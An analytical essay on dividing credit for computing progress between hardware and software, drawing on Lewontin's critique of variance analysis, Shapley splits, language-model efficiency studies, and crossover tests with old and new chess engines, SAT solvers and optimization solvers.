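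Geneticists have argued about this problem for much longer, because every organism is a joint product of its genes and its environment. Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, was answering people who treated the genetic share of the variation in a human trait as a guide to how far a change of environment could alter it. His argument applies to any causes that work together:

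1. Some causes are alternatives and others work together. A disorder may come from one rare gene or from the small effects of many genes, and research may be able to show which. Genes and environment are not alternatives in this sense, since every trait depends on both.
2. When causes work together, nobody can say how much of a single result each one produced. If two men lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick is absurd.
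3. Researchers therefore ask something else, namely how much of the *variation* in a population goes with variation in each cause.
4. The answer depends on which individuals happen to be in the population. If the mix of environments changes, the shares change, even though every gene works as it did before.
5. Different causal arrangements can produce the same shares. Genes may explain little of the variation because they have little effect, or because everyone has the same ones.
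6. The shares therefore do not tell us what would happen if someone changed one of the causes.

The third step uses a method called the analysis of variance. In Lewontin's notation, slightly simplified, it divides an individual's deviation from the average like this:

*Y* − *m* = (*G* − *m*) + (*E* − *m*) + *GE* + *e*

Here *Y* is the individual's trait, such as a plant's height, and *m* is the population average. *G* is the average for plants with the same genes, and *E* is the average for plants in the same environment. *GE* is the interaction, which is whatever a particular combination of genes and environment adds beyond their separate effects, and *e* is everything else. The fourth step follows from the equation because *G* and *E* are averages over the population.

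Lewontin wanted to predict the effect of a change from a *norm of reaction*, which gives the result for every combination of genes and environment. He allowed that the analysis of variance shows how the causes work in one case, when the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment, because the effects then add up.

This exception matters for AI because it becomes the constant-factor assumption behind effective compute when we replace genotypes with programs and environments with machines, and measure performance in logarithms. Even where that assumption holds, each cause's share of the *variation* depends on the sample, because a cause that hardly varies within a sample can't explain much of the variation in it.

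According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability*, most philosophers of biology accept Lewontin's conclusion. Neven Sesardic strongly rejects it, and others have defended a causal reading of the shares in more limited ways. They disagree partly about whether interactions are large enough to matter, which experiments can settle. Such experiments are nearly impossible for complex human traits, because nobody can raise the same person in several environments. They are easier in AI, where researchers can run an old program on a new machine. Chess programmers have found cases in which the order matters.

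### An example with a strong interaction

Suppose that a new program needs more memory than the old machine has, so that it brings no improvement until the new machine arrives. Performance in the four possible combinations is as follows:

| | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Old machine | 1 | 1 |
| New machine | 3 | 30 |

The total gain is 30-fold. If the new machine comes first, it raises performance from 1 to 3, which on a logarithmic scale is log 3 / log 30, or 32 percent of the gain. The new program then raises performance from 3 to 30 and gets the other 68 percent. If the program comes first, performance stays at 1 until the new machine raises it to 30, so the machine gets 100 percent. Logarithms no longer make the shares independent of the order, because the program multiplies performance by 1 on the old machine and by 10 on the new one.

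The *Shapley value*, a rule from the theory of cooperative games, averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. With two factors there are two orders, so hardware's share is

½ × (log 3 / log 30) + ½ × (log 30 / log 30) ≈ 66%

and software's share is 34 percent. We can also read this as a rule for the corner piece. The machine alone is worth a factor of 3 and the program alone is worth nothing, so the remaining factor of 10 belongs to the combination. The Shapley value gives half of that factor, in logarithms, to each side.

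The rule's shares always add up to the whole gain, and it treats the factors symmetrically, so nobody has to defend a particular order. But the new machine's 66 percent share doesn't describe anything that would have happened. The machine alone would have produced 32 percent of the gain, and there would have been no gain without it. Someone deciding whether to spend money on machines or on programmers needs the table, which can't be recovered from the average.

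The average also depends on two choices that have nothing to do with computers, one of which is the scale. If we measure performance in plain units instead of logarithms, hardware is credited with 2 of the 29 units when it is counted first and all 29 when it is counted last, for an average of 53 percent.

The other choice is how finely we divide the factors. Suppose the new machine required cheaper chips and a larger budget, and neither was any use without the other. There are now three factors and six possible orders. The program contributes only in the two orders where it comes last, so its share falls from 34 to 23 percent and the two hardware factors together rise to 77 percent, even though the machine and the program are the same as before. This is awkward for AI, where there is a good case for treating spending, price and data as separate factors.

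### Earlier splits for images and text

The first Shapley splits of progress in neural networks are now mostly of historical interest. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) studied programs that identify the object in a photograph. They fitted an equation that predicts a program's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, from its training compute, the number of training images and the year. The year stands for better algorithms because it captures any improvement that compute and data don't explain. For pairs of well-known programs, they then averaged each factor's contribution over the six orders in which compute, data and algorithms could change.

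The split depended heavily on which two models were compared. Algorithms accounted for 71 percent of the improvement from AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks popular, to ResNeXt-101. From ResNeXt-101 to the later BiT-L, algorithms accounted for 25 percent and compute for 50 percent. Epoch AI, where Erdil and Besiroglu worked, summarized the overall split as roughly 45 percent compute, 45 percent algorithms and 10 percent data. The shares barely changed when Erdil and Besiroglu measured improvement in log-odds instead of accuracy.

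They also found that software gets more credit when the target is harder. By their estimates, the compute needed for 60 percent accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88 percent halved about every three weeks. An old method might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a modern score, or might never reach it, so for a hard enough target almost all of the improvement seems to come from better algorithms.

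For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found a more one-sided split. They measured how well about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next word of standard texts. The Shapley shares were 60 to 95 percent for larger models and more data, and 5 to 40 percent for better algorithms. From a simple network of 2012 to GPT-3, the split was 81 to 19. Part of the difference from the image results arises because this paper counts additional data as compute scaling. If we group the image results in the same way, the split from AlexNet to ViT-e, the latest program in the image study, is 58 to 42.

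The same paper also contains a logarithmic split, and it gives software much more credit. Between 2014 and 2023, by its estimates, compute grew about a millionfold and better algorithms were worth another factor of 22,000. Compute's share is then

log 1,000,000 / log (1,000,000 × 22,000) ≈ 58%

The 58 and 81 percent figures differ partly because the Shapley calculation measured the fall in perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, while the logarithmic split measured the growth in effective compute. The Shapley calculation also compares two particular models, while the logarithmic split uses trends for the whole field. Quoting either figure as "the" share of compute in that decade leaves out a choice of method that changes the answer by more than 20 points.

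Neither study could detect an interaction like the one in the example, because both equations assume that a year of better algorithms is worth the same multiple of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the benefit of scale changed over time, and these fitted the data almost equally well. They warned that algorithms and compute had improved together. A later paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), argues that many of the measured gains in algorithms may result from growing compute.

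### Evidence from 809 language models

The largest recent attempt to divide the credit is by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. Their main innovation was to separate software progress that everyone shares from methods that belong to one developer, the "secret sauce" of the title. The equation is

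ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = β₀ + β₁ · log₁₀(*c*) + δ + ν + ε

where *y* is a model's score after a correction for lucky guesses, and *c* is its training compute. The term δ depends only on which of three periods the model comes from, so it measures shared progress. The term ν depends only on the developer, and ε is whatever remains, such as a good or bad choice made for one model. The left side is the log-odds of the score.

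They estimated β₁ at 0.79. Ten times the compute therefore adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to lift a score from 50 to 69 percent. Shared progress between the first period and the last added 0.69. As a compute-equivalent gain, that is

10^(0.692 / 0.789) ≈ 7.5

A developer in early 2023 would thus have needed 7.5 times as much compute as one in late 2024 to get the same score. The compute needed fell about 3.5-fold a year, which is within the range of the other published estimates.

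Differences between developers were larger. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Even among models from the same developer, after adjusting for date, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

#### Differences among models

The paper divides credit for two easily confused things. The first is the variation among the 809 models. A Shapley split attributes 32 percent of it to training compute, or 45 percent if the sample includes only major developers. It attributes between 3 and 10 percent to shared progress, depending on the sample. In the full sample, compute, date and developer leave 47 percent unexplained.

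Shared progress can matter a great deal even though it creates few differences among models of the same date, since all developers benefit from it at about the same time. By contrast, a model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. If all developers had used the same amount of compute in any given year and ten times as much the next, compute would explain none of the differences within a year but much of the growth between years. This example applies Lewontin's fourth step to models instead of organisms.

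#### Growth over time

The paper also divides the change between two particular models. At the frontier, it compares the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30 to 85 percent, and training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold. The paper then makes the same calculation for the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15 percent. That was at first Google's Flan-UL2 and later Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which used about a fiftieth of the compute. The contributions, in log-odds, are these:

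| Source of the change | Best model | Smallest model scoring 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Everything else about the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute accounts for more than the whole improvement, because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for its compute and developer. For small models, compute fell and software made up for the loss, about half through shared progress and half through developers' own methods. If the comparison includes small developers, the compute needed for the same score fell about 8,000-fold.

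Both columns can be right. They follow different models through the same period, one selecting for high scores and the other for low compute. How much of the progress was due to software therefore depends on whether someone wants the best model available or last year's quality at a lower price. But the small-model column probably overstates software's contribution, because Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and then distilling from it, and the count leaves out the larger model's compute.

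Mertens and colleagues also report that compute's share of frontier performance rose from 77 percent for Llama 2 70B to 88 percent for GPT-4.5. These percentages are weaker evidence than the table because they divide a model's whole score rather than a gain in score, so their level depends partly on a convention about where to start counting compute. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if the count starts at about 10^18 FLOP. If it started at 10^21, they would be about 62 and 84 percent, so the share would still rise.

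#### How far to trust the result

The main weakness of the frontier comparison is its starting point. The sample's first "frontier" model, Llama 2, was well behind the real frontier when Meta released it in July 2023, because OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 four months earlier. GPT-4.5 followed nineteen months after Llama 2. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI finds for frontier models, compute would have grown about 13-fold in that time, not 5,000-fold. In the paper's equation, a 13-fold increase adds 0.88 to the log-odds, compared with 0.69 from shared progress, so compute would get about 56 percent of their combined contribution. This rough recalculation suggests that the lopsided result comes mostly from the choice of models.

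The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is also uncertain. OpenAI has not published it, and Mertens and his co-authors relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai for large proprietary models. If the estimate is too high, the calculation gives compute too much credit and makes GPT-4.5 look inefficient for its size, so some of the −1.3 in the table may come from that error.

They repeated the analysis without these estimates, which made DeepSeek-V3 the best model of the last period. Compute then grew only about 80-fold, and its contribution fell to 1.5, roughly twice the 0.7 from shared progress. Compute still comes first, though by much less. (The total printed for this version is 2.5, but its parts add up to 1.2 and the two scores differ by 1.8, so there is a mistake somewhere in that column.)

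Extra compute may also help some models more than others. Ten times the compute added 0.47 to the log-odds among the 61 largest models from major developers, and 1.10 among the 61 smaller ones. The frontier comparison involves large models, so the lower figure may suit it better. With that figure, compute contributed 1.7 and shared progress 0.8, and the gain from shared progress becomes about 50-fold instead of 7.5-fold. Compute's contribution again falls to about twice that of shared progress, though each group is small and the margins of error are wide.

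Mertens and colleagues tested for an interaction by letting the value of compute change from one period to the next. It rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, as one would expect if newer methods gain more from scale. The increase was not statistically significant, and they fairly concluded that there was no evidence of a change. But the test was weak. The 95 percent interval for the change runs from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.5, so the data are consistent with the constant-factor assumption but also with a large violation of it, in which the value of compute nearly doubled.

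By their estimates, all of the shared gain had arrived by the middle period, from late 2023 to mid-2024. The whole field is unlikely to have stopped improving its methods in 2024. A better explanation may be that most of the 809 entries are modified versions of about 200 base models. If somebody uploads a modified version of a 2023 model in 2025, the equation counts its 2023 methods as 2025 methods, which would make recent progress look slower than it was.

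The study also excludes reasoning models, because the data don't record the compute they use while working on a question. When the researchers added back the ten excluded models, including OpenAI's o1, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. On a test of difficult mathematics, compute's share of frontier performance fell slightly, from 75 to 73 percent, instead of rising, and the shared gain was 11-fold.

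These exclusions matter more now than they did in March 2025, when the data end. The equation counts compute as six operations per parameter and token, mostly from the first pass over the training text, so it is poorly suited to counting long reinforcement learning runs. Applying it unchanged to the models of 2026 would attribute all the gains from reasoning training to software, including those that came from using more chips.

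## Running old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones

Studies of released language models have to estimate the effects of compute and methods statistically, because the models differ in many ways at once. Chess programs and mathematical solvers allow a more direct test. Many old versions still run on current computers, so researchers can run an old and a new program on both an old and a new machine and record all four results. If the new program beats the old one by the same factor on both machines, the constant-factor assumption holds. If its lead is larger on the new machine, part of the gain comes from using the new program and the new machine together.

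Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed such a test for chess in 2021, in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, and offered up to $10,000 for a good one. He wanted to divide progress among three causes:

- better software
- bigger computers
- software that is better adapted to bigger computers

Programmers adapt their programs to the machines they have. In 1995 they designed chess programs to play well with the little calculation a computer could then do in a few minutes. Comparing an old and a new program at modern speeds therefore tests the old one under conditions it was not designed for.

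Christiano proposed measuring two ratios. The first is the old machine's compute divided by the compute the new program needs to play as well as the old program does on that machine. The second is the compute the old program needs to match the new program on the new machine, divided by the new machine's compute. The first ratio measures better software alone, while the second also includes the new program's adaptation to newer hardware. In his invented example, the new program needs only 1 percent of the old machine's compute, a hundredfold gain, but the old program needs 10,000 times the new machine's compute. Adaptation would then account for the remaining factor of 100. He added that the first ratio may be too low, because programmers have mostly stopped trying to make programs play well on tiny computers.

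### Chess

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two experiments of this kind. The first used Stockfish, a free chess program that has been among the strongest for about a decade. Between the releases of version 3 in 2013 and version 13 in 2021, the speed at which a good home processor could run Stockfish rose about eightfold, from 10 million to 78 million positions a second.

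In games of 30 seconds or less, Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13. Eight times as much, the equivalent of eight years of better hardware, gained it 189 Elo points. That is 50 percent of the 379-point gap between the two versions on an independent rating list. The Stockfish team's own tests put the gap at 631 points, which would lower hardware's share to 30 percent, but those tests play versions of one program against each other, which exaggerates the differences. Hippke concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50 percent of the progress and software the rest.

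This probably gives hardware too much credit. Rating lists normally compare programs at equal computing power, and in that case the 379 points are the effect of software alone. The 189 points from hardware come on top, which makes hardware's share

189 / (189 + 379) ≈ 33%

or 23 percent with the larger gap. One can also avoid ratings and count doublings. An eightfold gain is three doublings and a 32-fold gain is five, so hardware supplied three of the eight, or 38 percent.

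Hippke also ran the comparison in the other direction, and Stockfish 13 matched Stockfish 3 with about a 27th of the compute. The two ratios, 27 and 32, are close, so adaptation seems to have contributed little in these eight years. But the 27 comes from only ten games, and the two versions were running at fairly similar speeds anyway.

The second experiment covered about 25 years. Rebel won a computer world championship in 1992, and its sixth version reached a rating of 2,415 on a 90-megahertz Pentium from 1994. Hippke gave it about 200 times as much compute per move on a rented modern machine and had it play Stockfish 13 on equal terms. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest, which puts it 941 points behind, give or take 63. Stockfish 13 is rated 3,630 at that speed, so Rebel's rating is about 2,689, or 274 points higher than on the Pentium. The full gap between Rebel on the Pentium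 and Stockfish on a 2020 computer is 1,215 points, so hardware accounts for 23 percent of it and software for 77 percent.

Hippke attributes the larger software share to diminishing returns from compute. He estimates that doubling a chess program's compute adds about 300 rating points when it has very little, about 70 in the range where people usually run such programs, and about 30 after ten or so doublings. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) describes an early sign of the same pattern. In the 1970s, Thompson played versions of the chess machine Belle against one another and found that each extra level of search added about 200 points up to a rating of 2,000, and less above that.

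An old program on a much newer machine therefore gains little from further increases in speed, while the best current program keeps moving further ahead. Over longer periods, hardware closes a smaller share of the gap. Hippke puts that share at about 50 percent over ten years and 22 percent over 25, and so rejects any fixed percentage. The share probably falls less steeply than these figures suggest, since the 50 percent comes from the calculation that seems to favour hardware. Still, the reasoning about diminishing returns is sound and is enough to rule out a fixed percentage.

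#### The missing combination

Hippke's 23 percent also depends on counting hardware first, because Rebel got a new machine before Stockfish replaced it. To count software first, we need a rating for Stockfish 13 on the old Pentium, which he did not measure. Another of his tests allows a rough estimate. On a modern computer, Stockfish 13 matched Rebel with an 800th of the compute. The Pentium offered about a 200th, four times what Stockfish needed to reach Rebel's 2,689. Over the whole range from an 800th to full speed, Stockfish gains an average of about 98 points per doubling, so two doublings should put it at about 2,900 or higher:

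| | Rebel 6 | Stockfish 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 Pentium | 2,415 | about 2,900 (estimate) |
| Modern computer | 2,689 | 3,630 |

If software is counted first, it accounts for about 485 of the 1,215 points and hardware accounts for the other 730. Hardware's share of the gain is then about 60 percent, compared with 23 percent when hardware is counted first. The same increase in computing power added 274 points to Rebel and more than twice as many to Stockfish.

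Christiano's third cause is clearly important over this longer period. No single number describes how much better the newer software is, because the advantage depends on the level of play. Stockfish can match the level Rebel reaches on a modern computer with 1/800 of the compute. But Rebel gained only about 36 points per doubling of compute. At that pace, it would need another 26 doublings, or about 70 million times the compute, to match Stockfish on a modern machine, and diminishing returns would push the figure higher.

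#### Programs that old machines could not have produced

The estimate of 2,900 assumes that Stockfish 13 would work normally on a Pentium, which is doubtful. Hippke gave both programs 128 megabytes of memory, which computers of the early 1990s could hold but rarely did. Stockfish has also evaluated positions with a neural network since version 12, and one reader of Christiano's proposal thought the neural-network version needed more memory than a 1997 machine had.

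A more serious objection, from another reader, was that even if an old machine could run the network, nobody could have trained it on the computers of the time. The reader's example was KataGo, a Go program that plays at the level of a strong amateur on a single processor core with almost no search. Older programs cannot reach that level even on large clusters of computers. On this view, the improvement came mainly from hardware that made neural networks practical, since the search methods are fairly old. Testing KataGo on an old machine would make all of the improvement appear to come from software.

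Christiano had partly foreseen the problem and asked testers to leave out opening books, endgame tables and learned rules of thumb if producing them took more compute than programmers of the old machines could have afforded. He also suggested using a version of Stockfish from before it had a neural network. Hippke left out the books and tables but used Stockfish 13, so the 77 percent credited to software includes any gains from the modern compute used to train its network.

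Christiano replied that he mainly wanted to know how far research effort improves software, and that he had seen no evidence that neural networks were a special case. That may justify studying chess, but it doesn't settle how to divide the credit between hardware and software. The test holds constant the machine that runs a program, but not the machines that helped make it. This omission hardly matters for the 2013 version of Stockfish, but it would make the result nearly meaningless for a language model, which takes months of training on thousands of chips.

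### Satisfiability solvers

Researchers have run all four combinations of old and new programs and machines on the Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT. Solving a SAT problem means finding out whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. For "(*x* or *y*) and (not *x* or *z*)", making *x* and *z* true is one solution. Engineers use SAT solvers for tasks such as checking designs, where a formula may have many variables.

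Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared three solvers from 1996 to 2003 with three from 2016 to 2019. They ran all six on a 467-megahertz Pentium III of 1999 and on a server bought in 2019, with 200 problems, a limit of 15 minutes for each and the same small allowance of memory. The table shows how many problems at least one solver in each group could solve:

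| | Old solvers | New solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 computer | 87 | 124 |
| 2019 computer | 124 | 198 |

Twenty years of hardware progress and twenty years of software progress each added 37 solved problems on their own. Together they added 111, so a third of the improvement required both. For individual solvers, software produced a slightly larger average gain than hardware. On average, an old solver solved 26 percent of the problems on the old machine and 40 percent on the new one, while a new solver solved 47 percent on the old machine and 95.5 percent on the new one. By this measure, about half of the improvement appeared only when new solvers ran on the new machine.

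Individual solvers varied widely around these averages. One old solver, siege, solved 37 problems on the old computer and 93 on the new one, but another, Grasp, improved only from 73 to 76. MapleSat, which had won the 2019 competition, solved the most problems on the new computer, 195. On the old one it solved only 77, fewer than siege did on the new one. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, but suspected that MapleSat's developers had tuned it strongly to modern hardware, which would make it a case of Christiano's adaptation.

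Tuning is probably not the whole reason for the interaction. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote SAT solvers representing different periods, all in the same style and without hardware tricks. One uses the backtracking search that was standard in the early 1990s, trying values and undoing them when they fail. It solved 6 problems on the old machine and 4 on the new one. Another also learns a new rule from each dead end, the idea that transformed the field around 2000. It solved 31 problems on the old machine and 98 on the new one. Faster hardware was of almost no use to the older method on these problems, probably because the number of possibilities grows so fast with problem size that a much faster machine can solve only slightly larger problems.

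The choice of problems affects the comparison. Fichte and his co-authors wanted problems that were neither too hard for the old solvers nor too easy for the new ones, and took them from competitions held around 2009 and 2012. They also left out parallel solvers, which the old machine could not have used properly, and compiled the programs with modern tools. Many of the oldest solvers had disappeared or would no longer run, and the team compared the search for them to "digging through a burnt library".

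### Optimization solvers

Airlines, factories and power companies use *linear programming* to find the best plan, such as the cheapest mix of shipments that meets every order, when the goal and the limits are simple sums. In *mixed-integer* programming, some quantities, such as the number of aircraft to send, must be whole numbers, which makes the problems much harder.

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compares the best commercial solvers from around 2001 with the best from about 2020. It estimates the hardware gain by running an old solver on a Pentium III and on a recent computer. The recent computer was 21 times faster on average across 33 linear programs, with a range of 16 to 47. The paper isolates the software gain by running old and new solvers on the recent computer.

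| | Linear | Mixed-integer |
|---|---|---|
| Faster hardware | 20× | 20× |
| Better algorithms | 9× | 50× |
| Total | 180× | 1,000× |
| Hardware's share, in logarithms | 58% | 43% |

Koch and his co-authors could not test the fourth combination, new solvers on old computers, because the new solvers don't run on 32-bit machines. Their figures therefore count the gain from hardware first, as Hippke's do.

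The 50-fold gain covers only the 105 mixed-integer problems that both generations could solve within a day. In the newest standard collection, the old solvers failed on 149 of 240 problems even on a modern computer, while the new ones solved those in an average of 104 seconds. If these failures were counted as if the old solvers had finished exactly at the time limit, the gain would depend on the limit. It would be 37-fold with a limit of one hour and 335-fold with 24 hours. If each failure counted as 100 times the limit, as in some scoring schemes, the gain would be 8,125-fold. Koch and colleagues sensibly report the 50-fold gain and the number of newly solvable problems separately.

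This may help explain why published figures for these solvers differ so much. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) quotes a 780,000-fold gain from software alone between 1991 and 2015, which works out to 76 percent a year. Koch's 50-fold gain works out to 22 percent a year. A study by Lodi, which Koch's team cites, compared versions of one solver from 1991 and 2007 and found an average gain of 68-fold.

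Commercial interests may also affect these results. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that the chief executive of Gurobi, a solver company, designed and analysed a well-known benchmark of this kind and had an incentive to show large gains. It adds that a time limit makes the older solvers look better than they are, so the benchmark may also understate progress. Some of Koch's team worked for Fair Isaac, which sells one of the solvers they tested.

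Better methods and better hardware strongly reinforced each other in chess and SAT, but they can also interfere with each other. A mixed-integer solver splits a problem into many smaller ones, and extra processor cores let it work on several at once. The best new methods reduce the number of smaller problems, sometimes to none, which leaves the extra cores with less to do. Koch and colleagues conclude that the two lines of development now partly work against each other, which they had not done in the past.

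### Do algorithms usually outpace hardware?

*Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, made the best-known claim on this subject. It said that in many areas the gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Its example, from the Berlin optimization expert Martin Grötschel, was a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about one minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

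Even in this example, hardware accounted for 39 percent of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. The example was also better than typical. Koch and colleagues cite an earlier study of linear programming, covering 1987 to 2001, which credited machines and algorithms with a factor of about 1,000 each. The council conceded that progress in speech recognition, translation and chess was hard to quantify because much of it was in quality rather than speed. Its evidence for a claim about "many areas" therefore came from a single field, and mostly from one model.

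Katja Grace's 2013 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute covered a wider range of areas: Boolean satisfiability (SAT), games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimization and machine learning. She found that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware, which would put software's share of the total between a third and a half. Chess programs had improved by about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, with about half the gain due to hardware, though the estimates were noisy. Most of these figures come from subtracting an assumed hardware gain from the total rather than from running old programs, so they are weaker evidence than the crossed tests.

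Grace shows how the choice of examples affects how much progress appears to have been made. In competitions, SAT solvers improved by only 5 to 15 percent a year. But researchers who choose problems afterwards to illustrate progress find far larger gains. In one list, a problem that took half an hour in 1994 took about a tenth of a second in 1996. The council's planning model probably has the same bias, since people remember the problems on which progress was spectacular.

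In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) tried to avoid this bias by taking their problems from 57 textbooks. They collected 113 families of algorithms, each family solving one problem, and traced the improvements through more than 1,137 research papers. They measured each algorithm by the number of steps it takes in the worst case, as a function of the problem's size, *n*.

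The value of a better algorithm often depends on that size. Suppose that an old method takes *n*² steps and a new one takes *n* log *n*. With a thousand items the new method is about 100 times faster, but with a billion items it is about 33 million times faster. Sherry and Thompson therefore calculated the yearly improvement at three sizes:

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement a year |
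|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 18% | 6% |
| One million | 30% | 15% |
| One billion | 43% | 28% |

Nearly half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all, even on large problems. Another 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, typically because someone found a far better method to replace one whose number of steps grew exponentially with problem size. The median family improved faster than hardware only on problems with more than a trillion items. The council's claim therefore holds for only a minority of algorithms.

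A problem with a billion items is only worth attempting on a big computer. Some of the software gains in the bottom row therefore became useful only because hardware had improved, even though the algorithms may be decades old. Sherry and Thompson also give every family equal weight, though a few probably account for most of the world's computing.

### Proved speed and speed in practice

An algorithm's worst-case number of steps is an upper limit that holds for every possible input, including ones that nobody will ever meet. An algorithm with a poor worst case may still do very well on ordinary problems, and may even be faster on them than an algorithm with a better worst case.

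The ellipsoid method for linear programming is guaranteed to have a running time that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports that, despite serious attempts, no version of it has performed satisfactorily in practice. Researchers got much better results with the dual simplex method, which lacks that guarantee. Koch's team found little theoretical progress in linear programming between 2001 and 2020, although solvers became nine times faster.

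Counting guarantees can therefore miss real progress. Sherry and Thompson give no credit when one exponential method replaces another, because large problems remain infeasible in the worst case. By that rule, the move from backtracking to learning solvers doesn't count as progress, although on the new machine Knuth's backtracking program solved 4 problems and his learning program solved 98. Their count also excludes approximate answers and better use of parallel chips, which make up much of AI programmers' work. They found almost no sign that better guarantees come with hidden drawbacks in the families they could check. Matrix multiplication is a known exception, since the methods with the best guarantees are too slow to use.

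In October 2026 AI systems proved several new guarantees of this kind. The most important concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT with at most three terms per clause. Computer scientists had long assumed that any method for 3-SAT needs exponentially many steps in the worst case, an assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. On 26 October OpenAI published an algorithm, found by one of its models, that refutes it. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the algorithm also counts the solutions exactly and needs only modest memory. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the proof-checking language Lean confirmed a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

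The formulas give some idea of what this means for practice. The best guarantee before October, which *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026) records, was about 1.307^*n* steps for *n* variables. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, writing on his blog, gives the new running time as roughly

exp(*n* / √log *n*)

If we take Aaronson's description (2026, in *Podcast about the Topic*) literally and use natural logarithms, the new formula gives fewer steps only when √log *n* exceeds 3.73, or above about 1.1 million variables. At that size, both methods would need a number of steps with more than 130,000 digits. The formula is only approximate, so the crossing point could be very different. With base-2 logarithms, it would be about 16,000 variables, and the number of steps would still have more than 1,800 digits.

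As of early December 2026, no practical SAT solver has been reported to use the new algorithm. Practical solvers succeed by exploiting regularities in real problems, and a better worst-case guarantee does not make them faster. The result also does not directly break existing encryption, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. Its immediate effect is on theory, because many proofs that other problems are hard relied on the hypothesis.

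The October result on the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, is even further from practical use. The standard fast method takes about *n* log *n* steps. OpenAI's algorithm takes about *n* (log *n*)^0.9999999999999, as Aaronson writes it. For a signal with a billion points, the formula saves far less than one step in a billion, and any extra overhead would wipe that out. Aaronson did not expect anyone to deploy it soon, and he knew of no direct practical use for the other results published with it, though he wrote this before the 3-SAT result. He did expect people who understood the new ideas to eventually find practical uses for some of them.

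Practical solvers are also improving in other ways. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) attributes the progress of mixed-integer solvers to better hardware and to decades of small improvements rather than any single technique. Koch and his co-authors knew of no leading solver that used graphics chips in 2020. The solvers' calculations involve mostly zeros, and graphics chips handle such calculations poorly. By 2026 researchers had found ways to use the chips effectively for linear programs.

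## Methods whose benefit grows with computing power

The newest chess programs and SAT solvers gained far more from a modern machine than their predecessors did. Some methods for training language models also gain more from added compute, and scaling laws let us calculate how much more. A *scale-dependent improvement* is one whose compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute used. If the gain rises with compute, a developer who adopts the method benefits more from it as they buy more chips, even without further improvements to the method.

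### How a gain can grow

Take two methods that learn from the same text, so that unlimited compute would leave both with the same error. The rest of the error, the part that compute can remove, is *a* · *C*^(−α) for the old method and *a′* · *C*^(−α′) for the new one. If the compute-equivalent gain is *f*, the new method needs only *C*/*f* to match what the old one achieves with *C*:

*a′* · (*C*/*f*)^(−α′) = *a* · *C*^(−α)

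Solving for *f* gives

*f* = (*a*/*a′*)^(1/α′) · *C*^(1 − α/α′)

If the two exponents are equal, the gain does not depend on *C*, which is the constant-factor assumption behind effective compute. If α′ is larger than α, the gain grows with compute. If α′ is smaller, the gain shrinks, and the new method eventually becomes worse than the old one.

Suppose that α is 0.06 and α′ is 0.08, and that the methods are equally good at 10^15 FLOP. Then 1 − 0.06/0.08 = 0.25, so the gain grows tenfold whenever compute grows 10,000-fold:

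| Compute with the old method | Compute with the new method for the same error | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 10^15 | 1× |
| 10^19 | 10^18 | 10× |
| 10^23 | 10^21 | 100× |

Both methods are the same in every row. Someone who compared them only at 10^15 FLOP would have concluded that the new method was worthless.

A gain "at 10^23 FLOP" is also ambiguous, because either method could be the one that uses 10^23 FLOP. In the last row, it is the old method. If the new method uses 10^23 FLOP instead, the old one would need about 460 times as much compute to match the result.

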